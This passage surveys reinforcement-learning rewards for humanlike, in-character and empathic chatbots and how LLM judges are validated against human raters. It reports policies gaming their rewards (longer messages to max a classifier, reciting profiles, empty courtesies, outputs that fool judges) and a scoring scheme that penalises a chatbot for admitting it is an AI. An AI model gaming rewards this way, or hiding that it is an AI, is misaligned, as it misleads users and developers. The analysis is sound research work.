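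The method is also only partly transparent, because GPT-5 returns 16 ratings without explaining them. A developer can see that a conversation got a 5 for building on the other person's message, but not whether it deserved that rating. If a policy learned to get higher ratings on that trait without getting better at it, it would still appear to have improved.

HAL's readable score makes some kinds of gaming visible but does not prevent them. DPO probably did more to limit gaming, since it never scores the policy's new conversations. Hasan and colleagues did not test the score in a PPO or GRPO loop.

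### Rewarding a tie

If the goal is to be indistinguishable from people, a reply that seems more human than a real person's has missed it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, build this into their reward. Their method, Turing-RL, trains a model to write what a particular person would say next, given that person's earlier messages. A prompted judge compares the model's reply with the one the person actually wrote. It gives a 1 if the real reply is clearly the human one, a 4 if it can't tell, and a 7 if the model's reply seems clearly more human. The reward is

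reward = (min(score, 5) − 1) / 6.

A score of 4 earns a reward of 0.5, and any score from 5 to 7 earns 0.67. Once every reply in a GRPO group scores at least 5, they all earn the same reward, so training no longer favors any of them. Wang and colleagues added the cap after early policies learned to write replies that the judge rated above real people's.

Wang and colleagues then had 360 people choose between real and generated replies, where a win rate of 0.50 for the model means that the two are indistinguishable. On Reddit threads, the rate rose from 0.41 before reinforcement learning to 0.50 after it, which was the goal. In conversations with chatbots, it rose from 0.49 to 0.57 (±0.05), so people picked the imitation more often than the real reply. With a cap at 5, the model still earns more reward for being slightly more convincing than a person. They acknowledge that the method has an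 obvious misuse, since a model that convincingly continues someone's messages is well suited to impersonating that person.

### Keeping the judge up to date

A cap doesn't help once the judge is out of date. In the formula h / (h + m), m describes the machines whose replies the judge was trained on. As the policy changes, it produces new kinds of replies, and the judge's training data has no examples of them.

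In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated user to resemble real people asking a chatbot for help, using a small classifier to score humanlikeness. In early experiments with a fixed classifier, the simulator reached the maximum reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. So they retrained the classifier every 25 steps, with half its data from the latest conversations and half from earlier ones.

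A conversation passed their final test if it fooled at least one of three separate detectors:

| Humanlikeness reward | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 11.3% |
| Prompted judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% |
| Prompted judge, comparison with a real conversation | 24.5% |
| None | 42.0% |
| Retrained classifier | 71.8% |

Three of the four humanlikeness rewards made the simulator easier to detect than it was without one. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) similarly reports that a judge's rewards rose while the policy's fit to real human replies worsened. *GLARE* (2026), which trains a model to predict how meetings continue, also keeps updating its judge with the current policy's output.

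However, retraining did not make the simulator indistinguishable from people. The simulator already passed 68.2% of the time before any reinforcement learning, so the retrained classifier mostly preserved its naturalness while other rewards trained it to stay on task. Gul and colleagues also trained a new detector on each simulator's conversations. On average, this detector gave the final simulator a 9.4% chance of being real, down from 25.3% before reinforcement learning, compared with 96.4% for real conversations. The training had removed the differences that its own classifiers could detect, but had left or created others.

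### Weights that follow the policy's weaknesses

HAL's weights stay the same throughout training, so the policy can keep improving a trait it has already mastered. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (Song, Li and colleagues, July 2026) presents AnthroDial, a framework that adjusts its weights as the policy learns. AnthroDial trains chatbots for private messaging in Chinese. It uses one set of criteria to filter the training conversations, supply the reward and score the finished policy.

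A conversation first has to pass a validity check. It fails if the chatbot reveals that it is an AI, claims to send a photo in a text-only chat or repeats a message word for word. Song and colleagues say that a deployed system should disclose that it is an AI, but their criteria penalise a chatbot for doing so, even when a user asks.

A prompted judge then scores ten dimensions through yes-or-no checks. Five apply to each message: natural style, concision, persona, limits of knowledge and rhythm. The other five apply to the whole conversation: consistency with earlier facts, fit with the scenario, emotional fit, initiative and overall development.

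For each dimension, the program keeps a running estimate θ of the policy's ability, from 0 to 1. It updates the estimate after each batch with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements. With the published settings, the first update moves θ about 31% of the way toward the batch's average score. The adaptive weight of a dimension is then proportional to

ρ × (1.20 − θ) × exp(−(s − θ)² / (2σ²)),

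where ρ is the dimension's fixed weight, s is its score in the current conversation and σ is a constant. The middle term gives more weight to weak dimensions. The last term gives more weight to dimensions on which the conversation scored close to the policy's estimated ability. Song and colleagues take the idea from education research, which suggests that learners gain most from tasks near their current level.

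Their 9B model, for example, started reinforcement learning with a score of 0.70 for consistency with earlier facts and at least 0.92 for each of the other four whole-conversation dimensions. Consistency gets 29% of the five dimensions' total weight under fixed weighting, and 45% under adaptive weighting if a conversation's scores match the estimates.

The last term can raise a conversation's adaptive score when the conversation gets worse. Suppose σ is 0.25 and a conversation scores only 0.2 for consistency, with the other four dimensions unchanged. That score is so far below the estimate that consistency's weight drops to 10%, and the group's weighted average rises from 0.83 to 0.87. Song and colleagues limit this effect by making the final reward 70% fixed-weight score and 30% adaptive score. In this example, the combined average correctly falls from 0.86 to 0.77.

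The same mixture gives the adaptive weights little influence. Messages count for 70% of both scores and whole conversations for 30%, whatever the policy's weaknesses. Consistency therefore accounts for about 9% of the 9B model's reward with fixed weights and 10% with adaptive ones. After reinforcement learning, the model's consistency score rose only from 0.70 to 0.71. Its scores on the other four whole-conversation dimensions fell slightly, while those on all five message dimensions improved.

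The larger 27B model did better. It passed every check in 16% of test conversations before training, 19% after fine-tuning on example conversations and 39% after reinforcement learning. The best model without this training, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached 32%. But the training and the test used the same judge, the same criteria and the same pairings of characters and scenarios, and no people rated the results. Song and colleagues also did not train a version with only fixed weights, so it is unclear whether the adaptive weights caused the improvement.

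## Scoring whether a chatbot stays in character

Consistency with earlier facts is only one of AnthroDial's ten dimensions, but it is most of what a chatbot needs to stay in character. A companion chatbot that mentions a sister on Monday and calls itself an only child on Tuesday has broken character, even if each message was warm and natural.

### Three meanings of persona consistency

A character can be consistent with the profile its developer wrote, with its own earlier statements, or with a way of speaking. Suppose a profile describes a retired ship's cook who never married and speaks in short, blunt sentences. A user asks about cooking and then about life at home, and the chatbot gives these replies in order:

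| Reply | Fits the profile | Fits earlier replies | Fits the style |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My husband taught me to cook." | No | (first reply) | Yes |
| "He died in March. I still set two plates." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Never married. Never wanted to." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Living alone involves several considerations, including nutrition and routine." | Yes | Yes | No |

The second reply agrees with the first but contradicts the profile, and the third does the reverse. Once the chatbot has invented a husband, no direct answer about the marriage can pass both checks.

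### Turning consistency into a reward

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces three automatic measures of whether a chatbot stays in character and uses one as a reward. A prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama model did the scoring. The chatbots played therapy patients, students and chat partners, as simulated users for training and testing other chatbots, but the same scoring could apply to a companion chatbot.

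*Prompt-to-line consistency* compares each reply with the profile. For a conversation of T replies, it is

(1/T) × Σ J(profile, reply),

where J is 1 if the judge finds the two consistent and 0 if it doesn't.

*Line-to-line consistency* compares each reply after the first with all the character's earlier replies. A reply fails if it conflicts with any of them, and the score is the share of compared replies that pass.

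For *Q&A consistency*, the judge writes five multiple-choice questions about the profile. The policy answers them in character as the conversation goes on, and the score is the share of answers that match the profile.

The cook's four replies score 2/4 = 0.5 on the first measure and 2/3 = 0.67 on the second. The first score assumes that the judge catches both false replies. It may not, because it reads each line without the rest of the conversation, and "He died in March" doesn't identify who died.

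In one of the team's sample conversations, the profile described a sustainability coordinator at a Wisconsin brewery, but the chatbot claimed to come from the Pacific Northwest and to work in search and rescue. The judge failed the two replies that made these claims, then passed three later replies about the invented job because they sounded like something an environmentalist would say.

As conversations grew longer, two of the untrained models drifted from their profiles while their line-to-line consistency scores rose. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect the scores rose because replies that have drifted tend to agree with one another. In the Q&A measure, the policy receives its profile again when it answers the questions, so it could answer correctly even if its replies in the conversation contradict the profile.

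To validate the judge, the team had thirty people rate replies from 1 to 6, then reduced the ratings to consistent or inconsistent. The judge agreed with people about 80% of the time and people agreed with each other about 73% of the time, according to the paper's tables, though its text gives 77% and 69%. The judge agreed with people most often on line-to-line consistency in open-ended chat, at 94%. But the untrained models scored between 0.90 and 0.99 on that measure, so a judge that labeled every reply consistent might have done about as well. For Q&A consistency in the same chats, agreement was only 50%.

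Some of the judge's errors were simple slips. It was supposed to answer "yes" if a reply contradicted the profile. In a sample conversation with a student who likes to connect ideas across subjects, the judge three times explained that the student's question fitted this profile, then answered "yes" anyway. The conversation scored 0.4, and those three verdicts account for all the lost marks.

### What training on consistency achieved

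Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PPO, using prompt-to-line consistency as the reward for every reply. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example conversations, and with KTO, which learns from replies already labelled good or bad.

| Role | Untrained | Supervised | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Student | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
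| Therapy patient | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

The paper's table implies that training cut the share of inconsistent replies by 95% for chat partners, 97% for students and 72% for patients. These reductions are larger than the paper's headline figure of over 55%.

For chat partners, reinforcement learning added almost nothing to imitation. The example conversations came from Llama and two other models that had kept to their profiles much better, so copying them may have been enough. PPO was worth adding for the patient role. Untrained models tend to play a depressed patient who is cured after a few kind sentences, and using a larger model doesn't necessarily fix this. Qwen3-32B scored 0.99 as a chat partner but 0.46 as a patient.

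The training reward and the final test used the same measure, though. The team reports that human ratings of the trained models supported the gains, but gives no figures. GPT-4o-mini rated the trained patients' conversations at 85% for clarity, 40% for adaptivity and 35% for informativeness. Without ratings for the untrained patients, we can't tell whether training caused the low scores.

The reward also assumes that a character never changes. A patient whose views gradually change would score lower, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise such shifts even when they are justified.

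### Several criteria at once

Checking facts against a profile would not catch the problem with the cook's fourth reply, which was accurate but out of character. *MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore has GPT-4o score every reply on basic dialogue skill, knowledge of the persona, and style. These criteria can conflict, because a long reply full of bullet points tends to score well on knowledge and badly on style.

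Here are four invented replies to one message:

| Reply | Style | Knowledge | Basic dialogue | Equal weights | Style weighted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In character | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| List of facts | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Dull | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

With equal weights, GRPO would reinforce the list exactly as much as the in-character reply. MOA (multi-objective alignment) instead adjusts the weights during training. It fits a straight line to each criterion's recent average scores and measures how far the current average lies above or below that line. The criterion furthest above its own trend becomes the *pivot* and gets the most weight. Liao and colleagues reason that this is the criterion the policy is currently most ready to learn.

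Suppose style is the pivot and counts double. The list now scores 0.65, which is above the group's average of 0.61, so GRPO would still reinforce it. In the second step, MOA keeps the largest set of replies that rank in the same order by style and by weighted total. The list ranks last on style but second on the total, so MOA drops it from the update and learns from the other three.

MOA also has the policy generate reasoning in character before it replies, and mixes replies from a stronger closed model into each group. On PersonaGym, a role-play test in which language models score replies out of 5, an 8B model averaged 4.58 after supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary GRPO lowered that to 4.34, and full MOA raised it to 4.75. A version with the reasoning and the closed model's replies but without the pivot reached 4.70, so the pivot contributed little on this test.

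The gain was larger on a second test, RoleMRC, where MOA scored 0.75 and GPT-4o scored 0.62. But part of MOA's training data came from RoleMRC, and GPT-4o presumably had no comparable training. The main evaluation has no human ratings but includes one example, in which the model plays a New Zealand teenager explaining neural networks to classmates. MOA's reply opens with "Whoa, guys" and soon adds "like, super stoked". GPT-4o's style criterion may well reward this, but some readers would call it a caricature.

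### Benchmarks and rewards built for role-play

*PersonaGym* mostly asks a character questions, while *PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) puts the character into a scene. It uses blog posts to build 1,000 profiles of ordinary people, partly because a model may have memorised how a famous fictional character behaves. The model under test plays the protagonist, Qwen3-32B plays everyone else, and three language models score the result on eight criteria. If these judges disagree too much, each submits its reasons and evidence, and a fourth model decides.

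Models generally did better on knowledge of the character than on coherent behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 4.42 out of 5 on knowledge and 3.67 on behaviour. Qwen3-32B averaged 3.81, ahead of GPT-4o's 3.74, but it was also one of the judges and played the supporting characters.

Shi and colleagues also use the scored scenes as training data, for imitation and as preference pairs for DPO. This is risky because a scene can end once the protagonist has shown enough of their background, personality, values, interests and experiences, and a character who simply announces all five at the start would meet that condition.

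Other reward models are built specifically for role-play. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025) presents one. Another, CharacterRM, is part of the Chinese benchmark CharacterEval and scores how well a character's words and behaviour match the profile.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation*, do without a judge. Their reward for each trait is

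log(probability of the text with the trait in the profile / probability without it).

If the trait "former ship's cook" raises the probability of "back in the galley" from 0.001 to 0.02, the phrase scores log 20, or 3.0. "That sounds hard" is about equally likely with or without the trait, so it scores roughly zero. Liu and colleagues use the reward to steer a model while it writes, without any training. As a training reward, it would give nothing to replies that any character could have written, but it would probably give the most to replies that recite the profile.

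### How training for correct answers affects a persona

A policy can also become less consistent with its persona when the reward doesn't score persona at all. In *PerMix-RLVR*, Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. The model's persona consistency score on PersonaGym fell from 3.19 to 3.06.

Their explanation is that the reward filters styles by how well they work. In a simplified model of the training, the probability of answering in a given style is multiplied by

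1 + (exp(1/β) − 1) × μ,

and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Here μ is the chance of a correct answer in that style and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose a model answers half the time like a textbook, with an 80% chance of being right, and half the time like a five-year-old, with a 20% chance. With β at 1, the multipliers are 2.37 and 1.34, and the childish style drops from 50% of answers to 36%.

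The remedy was to add a randomly chosen persona before each training problem and keep the reward unchanged. Persona consistency rose to 3.41, and average accuracy on a harder mathematics test was 47.1%, compared with 46.8% for training without personas.

The filter is probably not the whole explanation. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same problems, which doesn't reward correctness, lowered persona consistency much further, to 2.53. Long training on text without any character in it may itself reduce consistency. Oh and colleagues also had a judge compare two existing models told to solve problems as a kindergartener. The judge preferred Llama-3.1-8B in 50% of comparisons and Qwen3-32B, which had been trained on correct answers, in 33%. But the two models also differ in many other ways.

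### Echo-N1's claim

Zhang and colleagues credit Echo-N1's humanlikeness reward with improving persona consistency, fluency and coherence. Neither of the model's two rewards scores persona consistency separately. The context-aware humanlikeness judge might catch a character contradicting itself, but its formula doesn't include the character's profile. The empathy judge may indirectly encourage consistency, because the rewriting step that produced its best examples also strengthened the companion's persona.

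The team's closest test of the claim is a private benchmark it calls its IQ test. For each question, annotators wrote 15 rounds of conversation. The model writes the next reply, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores it. The questions test whether the model keeps a steady identity without confusing "I" and "you", recalls earlier details, handles time and applies common sense. Qwen3-32B scored 45.45 before fine-tuning. Its score fell to 29.09 after supervised fine-tuning and recovered only to 34.55 after reinforcement learning.

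Every published score on this test matches a multiple of 1/55 after rounding, so the test probably had 55 questions. In that case, the model went from 25 correct answers to 16 and then to 19. The gain of three could easily be chance. The loss of nine is harder to attribute to chance, but how many of those questions concerned identity can't be determined from a single total.

Zhang and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, of which only 4.45% was high-quality companion conversation. Most of the other companion-style material was role-play, which they consider too different from companionship. Over the same training, Echo-N1's humanlikeness score on CharacterEval rose from 2.85 to 3.12. CharacterEval also measures how well behaviour fits a persona, but the team left that dimension out because they considered it less applicable to their goal. The claim about persona consistency therefore has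 no direct evidence, and the closest indirect evidence suggests the opposite.

### Cheap ways to score well

The easiest way for a chatbot to stay consistent with its profile is to repeat it. One sample conversation from Abdulhai and colleagues has a social work student who is proud of her Puerto Rican heritage and loves to cook. In five replies, she says five times that food connects people or cultures, introduces herself twice as a "social justice advocate", and thanks the other speaker twice for his interest in her story. The judge gave her the maximum score of 1.0. The brewery worker with the invented rescue career was much more enjoyable to talk to but got 0.6.

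A chatbot can also score well by saying nothing that anyone could contradict. If a specific reply has a 10% chance of failing the profile check, it scores 0.9 on average, while an empty courtesy scores 1. Line-to-line scoring strengthens this incentive as a conversation goes on. If every earlier reply brings a 2% risk of conflict, the thirtieth reply passes only 56% of the time, unless the character has avoided committing to anything. In another sample, the judge passed a reply that only thanked the other speaker and called her dedication to nature inspiring.

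These samples came from untrained models, so they show that the judge accepts such replies, but not that training produces them. Abdulhai and colleagues do not report either habit in their trained models, though they anticipated the first, since the patient's prompt forbids repeating the background. Liao and colleagues warn that a policy can similarly raise its persona knowledge score by padding its replies with redundant facts. They added the stronger model's replies partly to discourage this.

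*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* reports the closest observation from actual training, though its reward was a small judge model's rating of the dialogue and did not involve a persona. The policies learned to reaffirm details of the conversation needlessly and to repeat recent turns word for word. A persona judge that checks only for contradictions would probably not penalize either habit.

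## Checking the scores against human raters

A persona judge that gives full marks to a character who repeats herself five times is measuring something other than what people enjoy. Developers can find such gaps by comparing the judge's scores with human ratings. But people also disagree with one another, so no score can match all of them, and any check has to start by measuring how well people agree.

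### Agreement beyond chance

Raters agree on some replies by luck. If two raters each call half of a chatbot's replies empathetic, they would agree 50% of the time even if they ignored the replies and tossed coins. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two raters agree on 70% of replies, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

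Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer dominates. If both raters call 90% of replies empathetic, they would agree on 82% of replies by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so raters who agree on 85% have a kappa of only 0.17.

Real empathy ratings are often this lopsided. Suh and colleagues had GPT-4o predict the ratings in SENSE-7, and its predictions fell within one level of the user's rating 96% of the time. But users had rated nine in ten of those conversations good or very good. When accuracy was calculated separately for each of the five levels and then averaged, GPT-4o scored only 29%. Always giving the same rating would have scored 20%.

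For ratings on a scale, researchers usually use *weighted* kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The common version squares the gap between two ratings, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Suppose that in each pair of replies, most people prefer one, and each rater independently matches that majority view 85% of the time. Two raters agree when both match the majority (0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%) or both depart from it (0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%), for a total of 74.5%. A perfect model, one that always gives the majority view, would agree with either rater 85% of the time.

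The calculation assumes that the raters depart from the majority independently of each other. Under that assumption, a model can agree with each rater more than the raters agree with each other without superhuman insight into empathy. A model that scores well above 85% against one rater's labels must be predicting something besides the majority view, such as that rater's quirks. For example, a perfect copy of the first rater would score 100% against the first and 74.5% against the second.

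Adding raters raises the score a perfect model would get. With three raters per pair, their majority vote matches the wider majority about 94% of the time, so a perfect model would score about 94% against that vote.

### Experts, crowd workers and language models

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared how three communication experts, crowd workers and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another responds. The conversations came from four datasets, each with its own questions, 21 in all. All three experts co-wrote the paper. Gemini received written guidance and three scored examples for each dataset.

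The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts' median rating, and 0.33 between crowd workers and the experts' median rating. The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for crowd workers, which doesn't match its table. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave ratings similar to Gemini's.

The comparison flatters Gemini a little. Each expert faced another single expert, while Gemini faced the median of three, which contains less individual noise and is easier to match. The medians also hide large differences between questions:

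| What the question asks about | Expert and expert | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the person's experience (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Conveying understanding (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Empathy, as a single question | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

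Experts and Gemini agree best on behaviour that is easy to see in the text, such as asking a question. Gemini does much worse on the single empathy question, which is the closest of the 21 to what an overall empathy reward is meant to measure. Its lowest kappa is for dismissed emotions, which is a problem for a training judge because it should catch a policy that dismisses emotions.

A newer open model shows a similar pattern. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on six of these questions and found a mean kappa of 0.58 with the experts' median rating, matching the best pair of experts. The model's lowest kappa was 0.35, for dismissed emotions, though this was higher than Gemini's.

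Crowd workers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. When a supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts marked it as dismissive, but one crowd worker thought it validated the person's emotions and another thought it showed understanding.

The crowd workers' generosity also affects reward models, because the EPITOME crowd labels in this comparison come from the dataset used to train EmpRL's classifiers. Crowd workers found a strong interpretation in 50% of the sampled replies, while the experts found one in 20%. EmpRL's interpretation classifier matched 85% of held-out labels, but those labels agree only modestly with the experts' (a kappa of 0.37), so the classifier's accuracy doesn't show that it meets the experts' standard.

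More recent models also come close to trained raters, with similar caveats. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), two raters from a university counselling programme scored 60 chatbot replies to Reddit posts for comfort, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsement (agreeing with the user's account of causes or blame). Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same replies.

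| Weighted kappa | Comfort | Reframing | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained rater and trained rater | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Trained raters' mean and Qwen3.8-Max | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Trained raters' mean and Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Trained raters' mean and lay raters' mean | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

On endorsement, both models agree with the two raters' average more than the raters agree with each other. The ceiling calculation predicts this for any decent judge, and Chi and colleagues warn against counting it in the models' favor. The kappa of 0.40 is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The team also chose replies that span the full range of Qwen's own endorsement scores, which tends to raise agreement because extreme cases are easier to judge.

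Untrained readers did worst on endorsement. Even by majority vote, they noticed only 18 of the 30 instances that both trained raters had marked. A developer who validates a judge against untrained readers could therefore count its correct labels as errors.

### What users feel and what readers see

All of these raters were reading someone else's conversation, and such readers tend to like what language models write. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), readers rated the empathy of replies to 101 Reddit posts. Replies from three language models averaged between 4.1 and 4.2, while replies from people with a background in psychology averaged 3.7.

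Participants in the conversation can form the opposite impression. In *The Illusion of Empathy*, Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2024) analysed 155 conversations in which someone discussed a news article with either another person or a GPT chatbot prompted to act like a highly empathetic person. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated human partners 5.42 for empathy and chatbots 4.04, although they rated the quality of the chatbot conversations higher.

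The two results don't contradict each other outright, because one concerns replies to personal troubles and the other concerns chats about the news. Liu and colleagues' participants also saw the word "Bot" before each chatbot message and were asked whether their partner had "genuine empathy". Some may therefore have marked the chatbot down for being a chatbot, and rewarding better wording can't remove that part of the gap. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which people felt less heard once they learned that a message came from an AI.

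Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the conversations without telling it which partners were chatbots. Its ratings averaged 4.98 for people and 4.10 for chatbots, reproducing the gap in users' ratings, and the paper's abstract describes them as aligned with users'. But across individual conversations, the correlation with users' ratings was only 0.07, and among chatbot conversations alone it was 0.06. GPT-4o's ratings matched users' on which group was more empathetic but were almost no help in predicting which chatbot conversations users rated highly. This is a more direct problem for reward models, which have to make that second kind of prediction.

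Classifiers trained on EPITOME did no better. The emotional reactions classifier scored chatbots above people, while users rated people higher. The interpretations classifier's scores had a weak negative correlation with users' ratings of chatbots (−0.19). If that relationship held during training, users would find a policy rewarded for more interpretation slightly less empathetic.

Experts' ratings of a reply may match the recipient's less closely than crowd workers' ratings do. One of the four datasets in the 2025 comparison by Kumar and colleagues includes ratings from the people who received the replies. On the six questions where crowd workers agreed with recipients more than experts did, the median kappa with recipients was 0.33 for crowd workers and 0.11 for experts. The team cautions that crowd workers and recipients may both tend to rate generously, which would raise kappa even if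 they shared no insight into particular replies.

So "validated against humans" can mean different things. Expert ratings are a sensible check on whether a reply uses a recognised skill, such as inviting the person to say more. A claim that users will feel understood needs to be checked against the users' own ratings. Those ratings also matter commercially, since Shayegani and colleagues found that felt empathy in SENSE-7 correlated with satisfaction at 0.64.

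### Single replies and averages

Researchers often validate a judge by averaging its scores over many replies and comparing the averages for different chatbots. This is a much easier test than scoring one reply. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared ratings from people and a panel of model judges on five traits, such as how guarded or deferential a reply is. For single replies, the correlations ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. They rose substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 25 chatbots. The single-reply correlations may also be too high, because the sample deliberately included many high and low scores.

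Averaging reduces random errors because they partly cancel out. If a judge's random error on one reply is typically 1 point, its error on the average of 100 replies is about 0.1. Each reinforcement learning update also draws on many replies, which gives some of the same benefit, so random errors mostly slow training down. A consistent error, such as overrating stock phrases of sympathy, doesn't shrink with averaging, so the policy can still exploit it.

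Average scores can also hide failures that users care about. In SENSE-7, users rated the whole conversation 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale when they had rated even one reply poor. A judge could track the average quality of replies quite well and still miss most of that effect.

### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is how often a judge picks the reply that people prefer. Calibration is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. A judge that assigns 90% confidence to its choice on every pair but is right on only 70% of them is badly overconfident.

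In a 2026 experiment by Kumar and colleagues, participants practised comforting a language model that played someone in trouble. A model judge scored each conversation by adding up three helpful behaviours and subtracting three unhelpful ones. Then 150 other people chose the more empathetic conversation from each pair they were shown. The researchers fitted a logistic curve that converts the gap between the judge's two scores into the probability that people choose the higher-scoring conversation.

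The second column below shows what the Bradley-Terry formula would predict if someone treated the judge's raw points as reward scores.

| Gap in judge's score | Predicted from raw points | Predicted by the fitted curve | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 73% | 51% | 51% |
| 5 points | 99% | 65% | 73% |
| 10 points | Over 99.9% | 79% | 93% |

Both sets of predictions always favour the higher-scoring conversation, so their accuracy is identical, but their calibration is very different. Predictions from the raw points are far too confident, particularly at a 5-point gap, where they imply near certainty but people chose the lower-scoring conversation more than a quarter of the time. Predictions from the fitted curve are underconfident at the larger gaps, even though the researchers fitted the curve to these same choices.

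How much this matters depends on the training method. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within a group, so multiplying every score by the same factor changes nothing. In a PPO recipe that subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, multiplying the scores by ten has the same effect as making the penalty ten times weaker. Echo-N1's empathy reward depends only on which of two probabilities is larger, so even extreme overconfidence in the judge doesn't change the reward as long as the correct probability is the larger one.

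The first row is a problem for all of them, because people chose more or less at random when the gap was 1 point. The sampled conversations ranged from those the judge scored highest to those it scored lowest, whereas four replies from one policy to the same message are probably much closer in quality. Many of the comparisons used in training may therefore fall in the range where the judge's preference is a poor predictor of people's.

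### The swap test

Echo-N1 used a swap test to detect position bias, showing the judge each pair of replies twice, with the order reversed the second time. A judge that picks whichever reply comes first both times is choosing by position.

A strict version of the test gives credit only if the judge picks the better reply in both orders. This changes what a score means:

| Judge | Accuracy in one order | Right in both orders |
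|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first reply | 50% | 0% |
| Always picks the better reply | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary accuracy cannot distinguish the first two judges if the better reply comes first half the time. Passing the swap test doesn't show that a judge can identify the better reply, because a judge that always prefers the longer one also passes.

### Echo-N1's humanlikeness judges

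Zhang and colleagues tested their humanlikeness judges on a standard test set and on *hard negatives*, which are bad examples chosen because a scoring model wrongly gives them high scores. The team collected these by training a policy against a prompted judge and keeping the strange outputs that earned high rewards. The percentages in the second column are all consistent with a set of 96 examples.

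| Judge | Standard test | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 42.13% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 43.66% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 50.72% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 43.28% | 50.0% |
| Echo-N1's judge without context | 90.83% | 90.6% |
| Echo-N1's judge with context | 89.45% | 31.3% |

The label here is who wrote the reply, which is a fact, so disagreement among raters doesn't limit how well a model can score. A model can beat people at this task, as HAL's regression did on its Turing-test conversations. The score of roughly 90% on the standard test is therefore believable as a measure of detecting authorship, at least for the kinds of human and machine writing in this dataset.

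The hard negatives are all machine-written, so a judge that labeled every example machine-written would score 100% on them. The judge without context isn't just giving every example the same label, since it also does well on the standard test. The prompted models' low scores partly reflect how the team chose the examples, because outputs that one prompted judge misclassified are likely to trip up others.

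None of this explains the 31.3% for the judge with context, which accepted more than two-thirds of the fakes as human. The two judges score almost the same on the standard test, so a developer who looked only at that column would miss the problem. The judge with context may accept fakes because it has learned to give credit for fitting the conversation, and an oddly worded reply may still fit. The team still used this judge for reinforcement learning, because accuracy on these tests did not predict how the judges behaved in training.

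### Echo-N1's empathy judges

The team built two tests for empathy. The first uses dialogues and preference labels from the same annotators as the training data. The second is *out-of-distribution*, meaning that its examples come from a different source than the training data. Another language model, Kimi-K2, wrote its candidate replies. The team fine-tuned WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter scalar reward model, on the same preference pairs it used to train its own judges.

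| Judge | Home test | Outside test |
|---|---|---|
| WorldPM (scalar) | 98.00% | 78.29% |
| Echo-N1's 32B judge | 93.30% | 69.00% |
| Echo-N1's 8B judge | 83.15% | 53.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 88.83% | 91.97% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 77.65% | 56.57% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 76.54% | 50.56% |

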